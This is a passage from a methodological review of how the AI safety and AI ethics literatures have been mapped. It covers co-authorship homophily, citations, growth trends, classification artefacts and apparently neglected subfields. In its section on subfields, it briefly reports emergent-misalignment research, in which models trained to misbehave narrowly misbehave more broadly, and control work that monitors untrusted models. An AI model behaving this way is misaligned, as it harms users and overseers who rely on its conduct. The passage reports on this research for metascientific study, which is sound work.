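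In 83.1% of collaborations, the two authors lean the same way. If authors in groups of these sizes had teamed up at random, the figure would be about 51%. Some of this 32-point difference comes from how the authors were labeled.

### Labels from a coin toss

Suppose someone labels every paper "safety" or "ethics" by tossing a coin, so that the labels cannot reflect any preference researchers have for their own kind. Each author has written three papers and gets the label that at least two of those papers have.

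If two authors share one paper and the coin flip labels it safety, the first author will also be labelled safety unless both of their other papers were labelled ethics, which gives a probability of 3/4. The same is true of the second author. The chance that both are labelled safety is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the chance that both are labelled ethics is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The total is 10/16, so 62.5% of collaborations look in-group. Shuffling the author labels gives an expected 50%, so in a large network the test would show a significant preference that doesn't exist.

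When two people coauthor a paper, that paper helps to set both of their labels, which makes the labels more likely to match. The effect is stronger when they share more of their papers.

| Papers per author | Papers they share | Collaborations that look in-group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |

Rewiring the links has the same flaw as shuffling the author labels, because it also separates the labels from the papers that produced them. A fairer baseline would shuffle the papers' labels, keep each paper's authors the same, and recalculate each author's label and the homophily. In the coin-toss example, this would correctly predict 62.5%. Each pair of co-authors could also be labelled using only the papers they did not write together. Roytburg and Miller did neither, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 51% and 83.1% would remain.

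The same problem affects another of their tests. When they removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. They attribute the rise to the loss of people who had bridged the two fields. That may be partly right, but the remaining authors probably have fewer papers each, and the table shows that a shared paper has more influence on an author's label when the author has fewer papers. Some of the rise would probably happen even if labels were assigned at random.

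### Better evidence from the network of papers

Roytburg and Miller built a second network, which links papers that share an author. This network largely avoids the problem because each paper's label comes from its own keywords. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the network's homophily would be 50%.

The actual figure is 71.2%, compared with about 52% if links between groups of these sizes were random. Roytburg and Miller think it is lower than the 83.1% because a few authors with papers in both fields make the literature look more connected than the people are. It may also be lower because shared papers do not inflate it. Either way, the 71.2% figure is the better evidence, and it shows that researchers who publish in one field tend to stay there.

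Ordinary specialisation could also produce this result, though. Someone who has written four papers on facial recognition and none on jailbreaking adds six links within ethics, one for each pair of papers. The same person would help make facial recognition and privacy look separate in a comparison of those two topics, even though both belong to ethics. One could test whether the gap between safety and ethics is unusually deep by calculating the homophily between two topics within safety, such as interpretability and red teaming, and checking whether it is lower.

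The share of mixed authors also suggests a partial separation. An author with two papers is mixed unless both are purely safety papers or both are purely ethics papers. If nobody specialised, about 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed. If everybody specialised completely, about 18% would still be mixed, because nearly one paper in ten is itself mixed. For authors with three papers, the figures are about 81% and 26%. The actual share among all authors with at least two papers is 51%. Two completely separate communities would have far fewer mixed authors, unless the keywords put many papers in the wrong field.

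### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. They then calculated how many of these chains pass through the researchers with the most co-authors.

| Share of chains that pass through | Actual network | Author labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
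| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But when the field labels are shuffled, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains, only 1.7 percentage points less than in the actual network. Most co-authorship networks have a few very well-connected people, and chains between almost any two groups tend to pass through them. The actual network differs more from the rewired one, which shows that it relies heavily on its hubs, but this would matter just as much for contact among safety researchers.

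Roytburg and Miller also call the connection extremely fragile and write that removing the top authors makes it decay far faster than in the null models. Their table does not support this. Removing 200 authors reduced the share of chains passing through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8% in the actual network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired links, so the actual network had the smallest drop. The share for the top 1% fell to zero after they removed 100 authors, but this also happened in both null models, presumably because the top 1% is only about 46 people.

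Their last test counts how many pairs of authors are connected by a chain of a given length. Only the preprint gives the full figures, in an appendix.

| Steps in the chain, at most | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of cross-field pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps even less often, at 15.0%. Ethics researchers seem to be thinly connected in general, which lowers the cross-field figure as well.

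The 21.5% also looks too high. Shuffling labels among the same authors should give a figure close to the average for all pairs, which would be 18% or 19% if the groups are of similar size. This may be because the shuffle included mixed authors, who are probably better connected, while the actual count left them out. The shortfall would then be less than two percentage points.

Separation is clearest at three steps, where cross-field pairs are the least likely to be connected. By seven steps, they are about as likely to be connected as the average pair within a field, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. Close collaborators therefore tend to come from the same field, but the wider network is fairly well mixed.

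### A network of 200 safety papers

The hand-picked LessWrong list of 200 papers gives a different impression. The two doctoral students who compiled it mapped co-authorship among its 1,815 authors and found that more than 95% were connected through a chain of co-authors. They also measured how strongly institutions prefer to work with others of the same type, such as universities or companies. The result was 0.087, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that institutions only work with their own type. The students see AI safety as a field where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

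This does not contradict Roytburg and Miller. A single joint paper would connect two groups of 900 authors, so connectedness is a very weak test of whether they form one community. The 0.087 is about types of institution, not fields. On the same scale, Roytburg and Miller's network of papers comes to about 0.4. The students also did not label anyone as a safety or ethics researcher, so their network cannot show how the two fields relate.

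Readers of the post objected mainly to the choice of papers. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that counting similar training programmes would raise the total to between 400 and 500. The same reader suspected that universities look central partly because these programmes borrow mentors from them. Another said the list reflects what a few well-known people regard as the canon. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and said they planned to try one. A canon is also likely to exaggerate how connected a field is, since famous papers tend to have many authors and the same people often write several of them.

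### Why do they seldom write together?

Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI already harms. The other complaint, from an engineering perspective, is that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller also blame separate conferences, funding and university departments. They suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields share many topics.

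Their data can't confirm this, since they show who wrote with whom but not why. Separate conferences are probably not the main reason. Silva found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the same seven large conferences on machine learning and language processing, where ethics papers outnumbered safety papers over the whole period. However, the three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers in six years.

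A difference in methods may matter more. In Silva's corpus, 37.6% of safety papers and 2.2% of ethics papers analysed the inner workings of models, while 1.1% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers studied people. The methods do overlap, since 68.5% of ethics papers also relied on automated metrics. Still, a specialist in neural networks and a specialist in interviews would have to learn a lot from each other before they could write a paper together.

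For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to value research with human participants less. Bo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over such research to incompatible ideas about what counts as valid evidence and to unfamiliarity with the methods. Many respondents also mentioned a shortage of time, money and participants.

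Bo and colleagues grouped researchers as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative, so their results do not directly compare safety with ethics. They also recruited mainly through a conference devoted to both fields. Its attendees are probably more open to working together than most of their colleagues, so the survey may understate the problem.

### Do the two fields cite each other?

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not capture every kind of intellectual exchange. Citations would be the obvious place to look for the other kinds, but Azmi and colleagues do not explain their figure for cross-referencing, so it does not help.

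The closest evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had a language model check whether each of 3,555 papers made any reference to the other field or its literature. It found such a reference in 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers, or roughly a third of all the papers.

Their headline figure sounds much worse. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that these papers neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor connect the two fields' concerns. Under the scoring rules, merely citing the other field or borrowing its methods does not count as real engagement. The remaining 163 papers fall into three groups:

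- 72 connect the concerns of both fields but say little about the other field's positions.
- 59 do both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging.
- 32 engage with the other field mainly to criticise it, and 26 of these come from ethics.

The 95.4% has no baseline for comparison. A paper on how robots can explore safely has little reason to discuss another field's positions, and most privacy papers probably don't discuss those of fairness researchers either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also deliberately excluded work presented as sociotechnical AI safety, which tries to bring social science into safety research. This removed some of the papers most likely to connect the two fields.

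Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, show how one could measure insularity with citations. Using about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, they compared how often industry-funded papers cited one another with how often they cited other work. They found a small preference, about 2%, for citing industry-funded papers.

A similar test for safety and ethics could use the ratio

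insularity = share of safety papers' citations that go to safety / safety's share of the papers available to cite.

For example, suppose half of the available papers are about safety, and 80% of the citations from safety papers go to them. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, where 1 would mean no preference and 2 would mean that safety papers never cite ethics. The calculation should exclude self-citations, because people who only work on safety will cite their own safety papers, and counting those would partly repeat the co-authorship result.

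The data would also need checking for missing conferences. Gnewuch and colleagues used Scopus and replaced NeurIPS with ICML because they could not match NeurIPS in their version of the database. NeurIPS supplied 1,038 of the 6,442 papers in Roytburg and Miller's dataset, more than any other machine-learning conference.

### Different words for the same problems

AI safety and AI ethics papers use different vocabulary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared word frequencies in the two sets of papers and found that words such as "injustice", "recourse" and "participatory" were typical of ethics, while "catastrophic", "backdoor" and "unlearning" were typical of safety. Silva found that only 8.8% of safety papers used the vocabulary of ethics to describe harm.

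Some of this difference is inevitable, because papers sorted into safety and ethics by subject will use different words. Cases where both fields work on the same problem are more interesting. Silva describes papers showing that filters for toxic language, which are meant to make models safer, can harm speakers of African American English. These papers present this as a problem of bias, not safety. Of the 254 papers in Silva's corpus that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Silva's definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, but that does not affect this count, because Silva recorded each paper's wording separately from its field.

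Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields share several problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Using titles and abstracts, one of them assigned each paper up to three risks from a combined list of the two fields' risks. Even among papers they classed as disengaged, 17% of the risks assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. The overlap is substantial, although nobody else checked the labels.

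Ethics and safety researchers who study the same topic may want different answers. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, ethics researchers typically want an explanation that the applicant can act on. Safety researchers are more likely to want to know which parts of the model produced the decision, so that they can monitor or control the model. An explanation that serves one purpose might be useless for the other.

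### Do they want different things?

Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, argues that the conflict between the two fields comes mostly from misunderstandings, such as the assumption that they compete for a fixed amount of money and attention. Häggström thinks it makes more sense for them to join forces against accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

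Silva sees a deeper disagreement about whose suffering counts. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. But Silva did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could count as mentioning no harm, even though concern for people may have motivated it. The figures do show that safety papers seldom describe the harms that ethics researchers study.

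Papers that address both fields show little conflict. For the 163 papers mentioned above, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the position each paper took on every risk or remedy it discussed. Of these positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified support and 1.4% were rejections. None of the 15 main themes was significantly more common in one field than in the other. The most common theme, that claims about safety need better evidence, appeared in about three quarters of the papers from each field.

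This is encouraging, but the 163 papers are an unusual sample, since researchers who consider the other field a distraction may never write about it. The samples, 71 papers from ethics and 92 from safety, are also too small to reveal modest differences, and nobody independently checked the model's coding.

Publication records are a poor guide to researchers' aims because people choose topics based partly on their funding, skills and chances of publication. It would be more informative to ask researchers in both fields how they would divide a fixed budget between reducing present harms and preventing future catastrophes, and how they expect the other field to answer. If Häggström is right, the two fields' guesses about each other should differ more than their actual answers.

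## What can maps say about how the field has changed?

A field can publish more papers without taking up a larger share of AI research, because AI research is growing too. Its topics and vocabulary can also change independently of each other. A chart of rising paper counts can't distinguish between these changes.

### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has the most detailed yearly figures. It covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, or 55,794 papers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

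- AI safety, in the sense of misalignment and the risks of frontier (most advanced) models
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Each safety paper then got one of 17 subfields and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
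| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. The largest jump in share came between 2023 and 2024.

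The 25-fold figure depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the true rise would be about half as large. The 5.5-fold rise in share since 2023 is better evidence because it starts from 101 papers.

The totals seem reliable. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted accepted papers at the same three conferences up to 2025. Their totals are within about 1% of those in the table for every year except 2021, when they counted 303 fewer papers.

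The low early counts also limit how many early papers the model could have wrongly included. It selected only 0.3% of the 2019 papers, so it can't have wrongly included more than about 0.3% of them. This error may be more common among recent papers, because many more of them mention alignment or jailbreaking for reasons other than safety.

### Changes in topics and contributors

Adversarial robustness, or resistance to altered inputs, was the largest safety subfield at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, research on scheming and deception, and monitoring grew from almost nothing.

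The early ranking is uncertain because only 105 safety papers date from 2020 to 2022. Since 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, a map of the whole collection would mostly show the last three years.

Some of the rise in interpretability may also come from how papers are classified. The classification counts interpretability as safety but puts explainability in another class, although both are attempts to explain how models work. If researchers who once wrote about "explainable" models now call the same work "interpretability", their newer papers would count as safety. Counting the two together for each year would show how much this relabeling affects the trend.

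Interpretability research on arXiv grew quickly from 2021 to 2025, but not clearly faster than AI safety research as a whole. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025, a 9.5-fold rise. In a separate search for all AI safety papers, which counted each paper once, the total rose 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. Because the two searches used different terms, their results can't give interpretability's exact share of the field.

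New topics in AI often arrive suddenly. Khanbayov and Kurban studied 80,814 papers from five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models, but the number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew much more smoothly.

They also tried to predict such surges from earlier publication patterns. Their rule, set using data from 2017 to 2021, caught 63% of the topics that surged from 2023 to 2025, but only 27% of the topics it flagged did surge. That 27% is twice the base rate of 13.5%, but the rule is still a weak basis for predicting which safety topic will grow next.

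The boom in language models probably explains part of safety's growth at the conferences, but not all. From 2023 to 2025, the share of papers with a language-model keyword rose 2.4-fold across the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied. Safety's share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose fourfold. If safety had remained a fixed fraction of language-model research, the two shares should have grown at about the same rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of conferences.

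Much of the growth has come from outside established safety organisations. The conference survey searched papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for names on a curated list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, or 16%. The share for the earlier years combined was about a third, calculated from the survey's figures.

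An out-of-date list could exaggerate this fall, since new organisations keep appearing. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 founded in 2024 alone, many of them very small. By its own estimate, the survey missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to explain a fall from a third to a sixth unless the misses were concentrated in 2026.

### Why ETO's share stayed near 2%

In its first edition, ETO reported that AI safety research grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, and in the next, by 312% from 2018 to 2023. In both, ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research, which seems to conflict with the steep rise at the conferences.

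Much of the conflict comes from comparing a single year with a six-year average. ETO's 2% is the share across all six years of each edition. Combining the conference papers from 2019 to 2024 in the same way gives 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. The conference share reached 8.3% only after the period ETO's data covers.

In ETO's data for 2019–2024, safety's share of AI articles seems to be closer to 3%. ETO lists 459,932 AI articles from China and puts China's share at 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.85 million AI articles worldwide. About 56,000 of these are on safety. But ETO revised its data between editions, so the change from 2% to 3% may not be real growth.

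Within that edition, safety grew faster than AI research as a whole in both of the largest countries.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety's share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |

These growth rates imply that safety's share rose by about a quarter in the United States and roughly doubled in China. But China has a lower share and its AI output is growing faster, which holds down the world average. In principle, safety's share could rise in every country while the world share stayed the same.

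The definitions also differ. ETO includes explainability, robustness and unwanted bias, which already had substantial literatures in 2019, so its count started from a higher base. The conference classification focuses on frontier models and misalignment, which few conference papers dealt with then.

ETO's 1.85 million AI articles also come from a far wider range of publications than three selective conferences. Even if ETO's classifier found all 585 safety papers from the conferences, they would make up only 1% of its safety articles. A hundredfold rise at the conferences would hardly be visible in ETO's total. According to the conference survey, its figures show how safety has entered mainstream AI research, not how the whole field has developed, since much safety work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts.

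### How a trend can be false

The simplest false trend comes from an incomplete final year. The 999 safety papers from 2026 don't include any from NeurIPS, which accepted 5,286 papers in 2025 by Khanbayov and Kurban's count. If NeurIPS accepts the same number in 2026 and 8.3% are about safety, the year's total will be about 1,440. Leaving out NeurIPS affects safety's share of papers much less, because that share is similar at all three conferences.

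Incomplete data can make a growing field appear to shrink. Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment papers on arXiv seemed to decline after 2020 because they had relied on bibliographies last updated in 2020 or earlier. When they added the papers from arXiv's AI category that their classifier scored above 75%, the decline became a rapid rise. They chose this cut-off partly by skimming papers, so the direction of the corrected trend is more certain than its size.

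Counts also grow when people search harder. The shallow review of technical safety research had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its *Methodology* explains the increase with "We looked harder and the field has grown," and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links would have become 360, so 440 of the 500 extra links would come from a more thorough search. If the field instead grew by 74%, as the arXiv count did that year, growth would account for about 220 of the extra links and the more thorough search for the other 280.

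Changing the search terms has a similar effect. *A genealogy of AI safety* began with exact phrases for each topic, then added synonyms and searched more fields and arXiv categories. It acknowledges that much of the apparent jump came from this broader search. The final version uses the same method for every year. It also drops the bare word "interpretability", which had matched papers from all over machine learning. Dropping it cut the count for that topic severalfold.

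Its timeline of events is harder to correct. Foundations and strategy, which include philosophical and mathematical work on advanced AI, fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. But the first period has only nine events, and the timeline covers recent years in much more detail. The field may well have shifted towards experiments on real models, but these percentages are weak evidence of how much.

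Applying one definition to every year keeps the standard constant, but the definition may suit recent work better. For example, a 2019 paper about stopping a robot from damaging itself as it learns could easily have counted as AI safety at the time, but a classifier focused on frontier risks and misalignment might put it under reliability. Classifying early papers this way would make the early count too low and the growth too steep. The conference survey's classifications are public, so anyone could check whether the reliability class shrank as the safety class grew.

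Dates can also influence a classifier directly. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the rough rules that labelled its training data used publication year as one clue. If a rule made recent articles more likely to count as safety, the classifier could have learned to treat recent vocabulary as a sign of safety research, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

### New words for old topics

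A topic can seem to disappear when researchers rename it. The timeline in *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no event after 2017 for reward modelling, which trains a model to predict which answers people prefer. But researchers kept publishing on it under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Searches for the two names would show one topic declining and another suddenly appearing.

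The word "safety" may not be a stable search term. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If researchers also switch to "security", a search for "AI safety" will miss some of their papers. The shallow review team added "steerability" to its arXiv search because some academics use it as a competing term for alignment.

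The opposite can happen if "safety" becomes fashionable and authors add the word to work they would have done anyway. Suppose 2% of all papers accepted at the conferences in 2026 were relabelled in this way. They would make up about 240 of the 999 safety papers, and the true share would be 6.3% instead of 8.3%, still about 19 times the 2019 share. Relabelling could explain the whole rise only if it accounted for 8% of all accepted papers, which seems unlikely.

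One way to test whether authors are increasingly adding the word "safety" to unrelated work is to check whether the average score for how central safety is to each paper falls over time. These scores don't measure whether a paper matters for the most serious risks. The survey's compilers wanted to measure that too, but found that language models judged it poorly.

Merging synonyms reduces the problem of renamed topics. Khanbayov and Kurban, for example, counted "LLM" and "large language model" as one concept when they compared conferences. But someone has to know that two names refer to the same topic, and merging the names can hide a real change in how researchers approach it.

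### AI-written papers and arXiv's limit

Paper counts are becoming a less reliable measure of research because AI makes papers much easier to write. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

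Some of this may be research that AI tools have made faster. But there are also more papers of narrow scope and more "salami" papers on arXiv, according to the journalist Gault (2026). Salami papers divide the results of one study among several articles. If researchers start publishing three papers where they used to publish one, the count triples even though the amount of research stays the same.

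AI-written papers can distort the raw count of safety papers more than safety's share of AI research, because they also increase the total number of AI papers. The share would still be misleading if safety researchers used AI writing tools more or less than other AI researchers do. Peer review partly protects the conference figures, but the number of accepted papers has also risen steeply.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi notes that rejected submissions also count towards it. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every co-author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

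The limit didn't stop the growth in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only 1%. One month can't show whether the limit slowed the growth, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

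Earlier rule changes may matter more for AI safety. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers unless they had passed peer review. Research agendas and arguments about governance often take these forms, so arXiv counts could show a false shift from conceptual to experimental work. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-written papers. A chart of monthly counts should mark each date.

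### Matching clusters from different periods

To show how topics develop, mapmakers often divide the papers into periods, cluster each period separately and look for matching clusters across periods. Each period contains different papers, so they match clusters by other shared features, such as cited works, authors or terms.

Suppose an early map has a cluster on reward learning that cites 40 works. A later map has a cluster on human feedback that cites 60 works, including 24 of those 40, and one on teaching robots that cites 20, including 12 of the 40. A common measure of similarity between two clusters divides the number of works cited by both by the number of distinct works cited by either. The reward learning cluster's similarity is 24/76, or 32%, with the human feedback cluster and 12/48, or 25%, with the cluster on teaching robots.

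| Rule for a match | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 20% | Reward learning split in two |
| Similarity of at least 30% | Reward learning became human feedback, and teaching robots is new |
| Similarity of at least 40% | Reward learning disappeared, and two new topics appeared |
| At least half of the later cluster's works come from the earlier one | Reward learning became teaching robots, and human feedback is new |

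All four histories come from the same citations. The same problem arises with mergers. A mapmaker can avoid much of it by publishing the overlaps, so that readers can see whether a split depends on a small difference in the rule.

The length of the periods also matters. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides AI conference papers from 2000 to 2024 into five-year periods. That may suit a 25-year history, but in the conference classification, 64% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2024 came from 2024. A single map of those five years would mostly show 2024 and would hide the change from robustness to interpretability.

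Overlapping periods make topics look more stable. If a topic gains ten papers a year, its clusters for 2021–2023 and 2022–2024 can share 20 of their combined 40 papers. That gives a similarity of 50%, even if the newest papers have little in common with the oldest.

Growth alone can also make two communities appear to split. In the earlier example of van Eck and Waltman's method, a network of 1,000 papers contained 100 on safety and 100 on ethics. With the resolution parameter at 1, the two groups merge if more than 5% of their citation links cross between them. If both groups triple in size while the other 800 papers stay the same, that threshold rises to about 11%. If 8% of the links cross in both periods, the first map shows one community and the second shows two.

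One way to avoid matching is to cluster all the years together and count each cluster's papers by year, but later research then helps determine where the early papers go. A fixed list of subfields, like the one in the conference classification, also avoids matching but misses topics that aren't on it.

Hand-made lists have the same problem as clusters. For 2025, the shallow review team added sections on model specifications and character training, among others. The review's *Methodology* describes the categories as specific to that year, so an agenda's absence from the 2024 list is not good evidence that the work is new.

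### Which changes appear in several sources?

All the main counts show rapid growth in papers, but at different rates. From 2021 to 2025, the number of safety papers rose 24-fold at the conferences and 11-fold in the arXiv search, while ETO's broader count rose about fourfold from 2018 to 2023. The conference and arXiv counts both grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, but they aren't fully independent, since many conference authors also post their papers on arXiv.

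The evidence for a growing share is good but covers less of the field. It comes from the three conferences and from ETO's figures for the United States and China. These sources use very different definitions and databases, so their agreement on the direction is more convincing than either source's estimate of the size.

Several sources also show growth in evaluations, or tests of what models can do and how they behave. At the conferences, tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost no papers to an established subfield. The shallow review gave evaluations their own top-level section in 2025 because there was so much work on them. The timeline in *A genealogy of AI safety* shows a similar rise, but its research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from the shallow review, so it adds little independent support.

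Interpretability grew strongly both at the conferences and on arXiv, but it overtook adversarial robustness only in the conference classification. That result depends on which robustness and explainability papers count as safety research.

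## Can a map show which areas are neglected?

A map can show that an area has few papers. There are four possible reasons for this:

- Nobody works on it.
- People work on it but publish in places the corpus does not cover.
- The work goes by another name, so the search missed it or the map put it somewhere else.
- A threshold or the list of categories removed it from the map.

Even if a sparse area on a map reflects a real lack of research rather than the way the map was made, that is not enough to establish neglect. Hardly anyone studies the safety of chess programs, for example, but little such work is needed. An area is neglected only if it gets less work than the problem needs, and publication records contain no estimate of how much work a problem needs.

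### Seventeen subfields at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives these totals for the 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026:

| Subfield | Papers | Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
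| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The six largest subfields have 89% of the papers, while the five smallest have 27 papers between them. Some small subfields are young, but that explains little of the difference, because most papers in the larger ones are recent too. The post describes control, model organisms and AI welfare (the interests that AI systems might have) as nearly absent from conference proceedings, but it does not call them neglected.

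Two other collections provide a rough check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. The 2025 shallow review lists about a year's worth of preprints, forum posts and other technical work.

| Area | Conferences | Three companies | Shallow review |
|---|---|---|---|
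| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 0 | 12 on theory, 12 on tools |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Control | 9 | 0 | 22 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 1 | No separate list |
| Biological risk | 3 | No separate category | 6, including chemical weapons |
| AI welfare | 2 | No separate category | Excluded |

Control looks much less empty in the shallow review, which found 22 items on it in one year, compared with nine conference papers in eight years. Those 22 items make up nearly 3% of the review's roughly 800 links, about seven times control's share of the conference papers. Much of the work on control evidently appears outside the main conferences.

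Neither collection can show whether AI welfare is neglected, because neither was compiled to find work on it. Anthropic describes its model welfare research on a web page, which a conference corpus could not include. Philosophy journals probably publish work on the subject too. The 608 Scopus records that Azmi and colleagues mapped include 12 from *Philosophical Studies* and four from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, although these may be about other subjects. Two conference papers are therefore weak evidence of how much work on AI welfare exists.

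### One category per paper

The conference survey put each paper in exactly one subfield, so its counts can miss a much larger share of the work in small subfields than in large ones. If 1% of the papers in the other 16 subfields also used model organisms, counting those 23 papers would raise the model organisms total from five to 28. If 1% of the papers outside interpretability also involved interpretability, its total would rise only from 657 to 674.

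Model organisms are especially likely to lose papers in this way. Researchers usually train a model to misbehave so that they can test something on it, such as a method for detecting deception, and the paper may then count as interpretability or monitoring. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* has no heading for model organisms and lists them as an example of red-teaming. The shallow review has no separate list of them either, but its 17 items on "emergent misalignment" would be good candidates for one. In that work, researchers train a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour and find that it misbehaves in other ways too.

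Control has a similar problem, because many control methods rely on monitoring an untrusted model. Some of the 53 papers on monitoring might be closely related to the nine on control. The classification prompt and code are public, so anyone could let the language model assign up to three subfields per paper and see which totals change most.

### Policy and the Global South

One would expect few policy papers at machine-learning conferences, since most policy researchers publish elsewhere. But other studies with broader sources have also found a shortage of policy papers.

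*AI safety*, the 2020 survey by Juric, Sandic and Brcic, reported a "severe lack" of research into concrete AI policies. The researchers searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers up to 2019, and found no significant amount of policy work before 2018. They acknowledged that there were many papers on governance but found few concrete proposals in them. Judging whether a paper makes concrete proposals requires reading it, and they had not read all of the papers.

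Their search may also have missed some policy papers. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results were relevant, which can exclude relevant papers with unusual wording. The search dates from January 2020, before the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, so it is not evidence of a gap today.

Azmi and colleagues also conclude that governance gets too little attention. Yet the most-cited paper in their corpus, with 104 citations, is about governing AI safety through independent audits. Their two search phrases probably missed much related work that uses other terms. *Mapping responsible artificial intelligence in business and management* found 1,942 Scopus papers on responsible AI in that area alone, more than three times as many as Azmi and colleagues mapped. Many of these would not count as AI safety under a narrow definition, but they show how much another search term can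 add.

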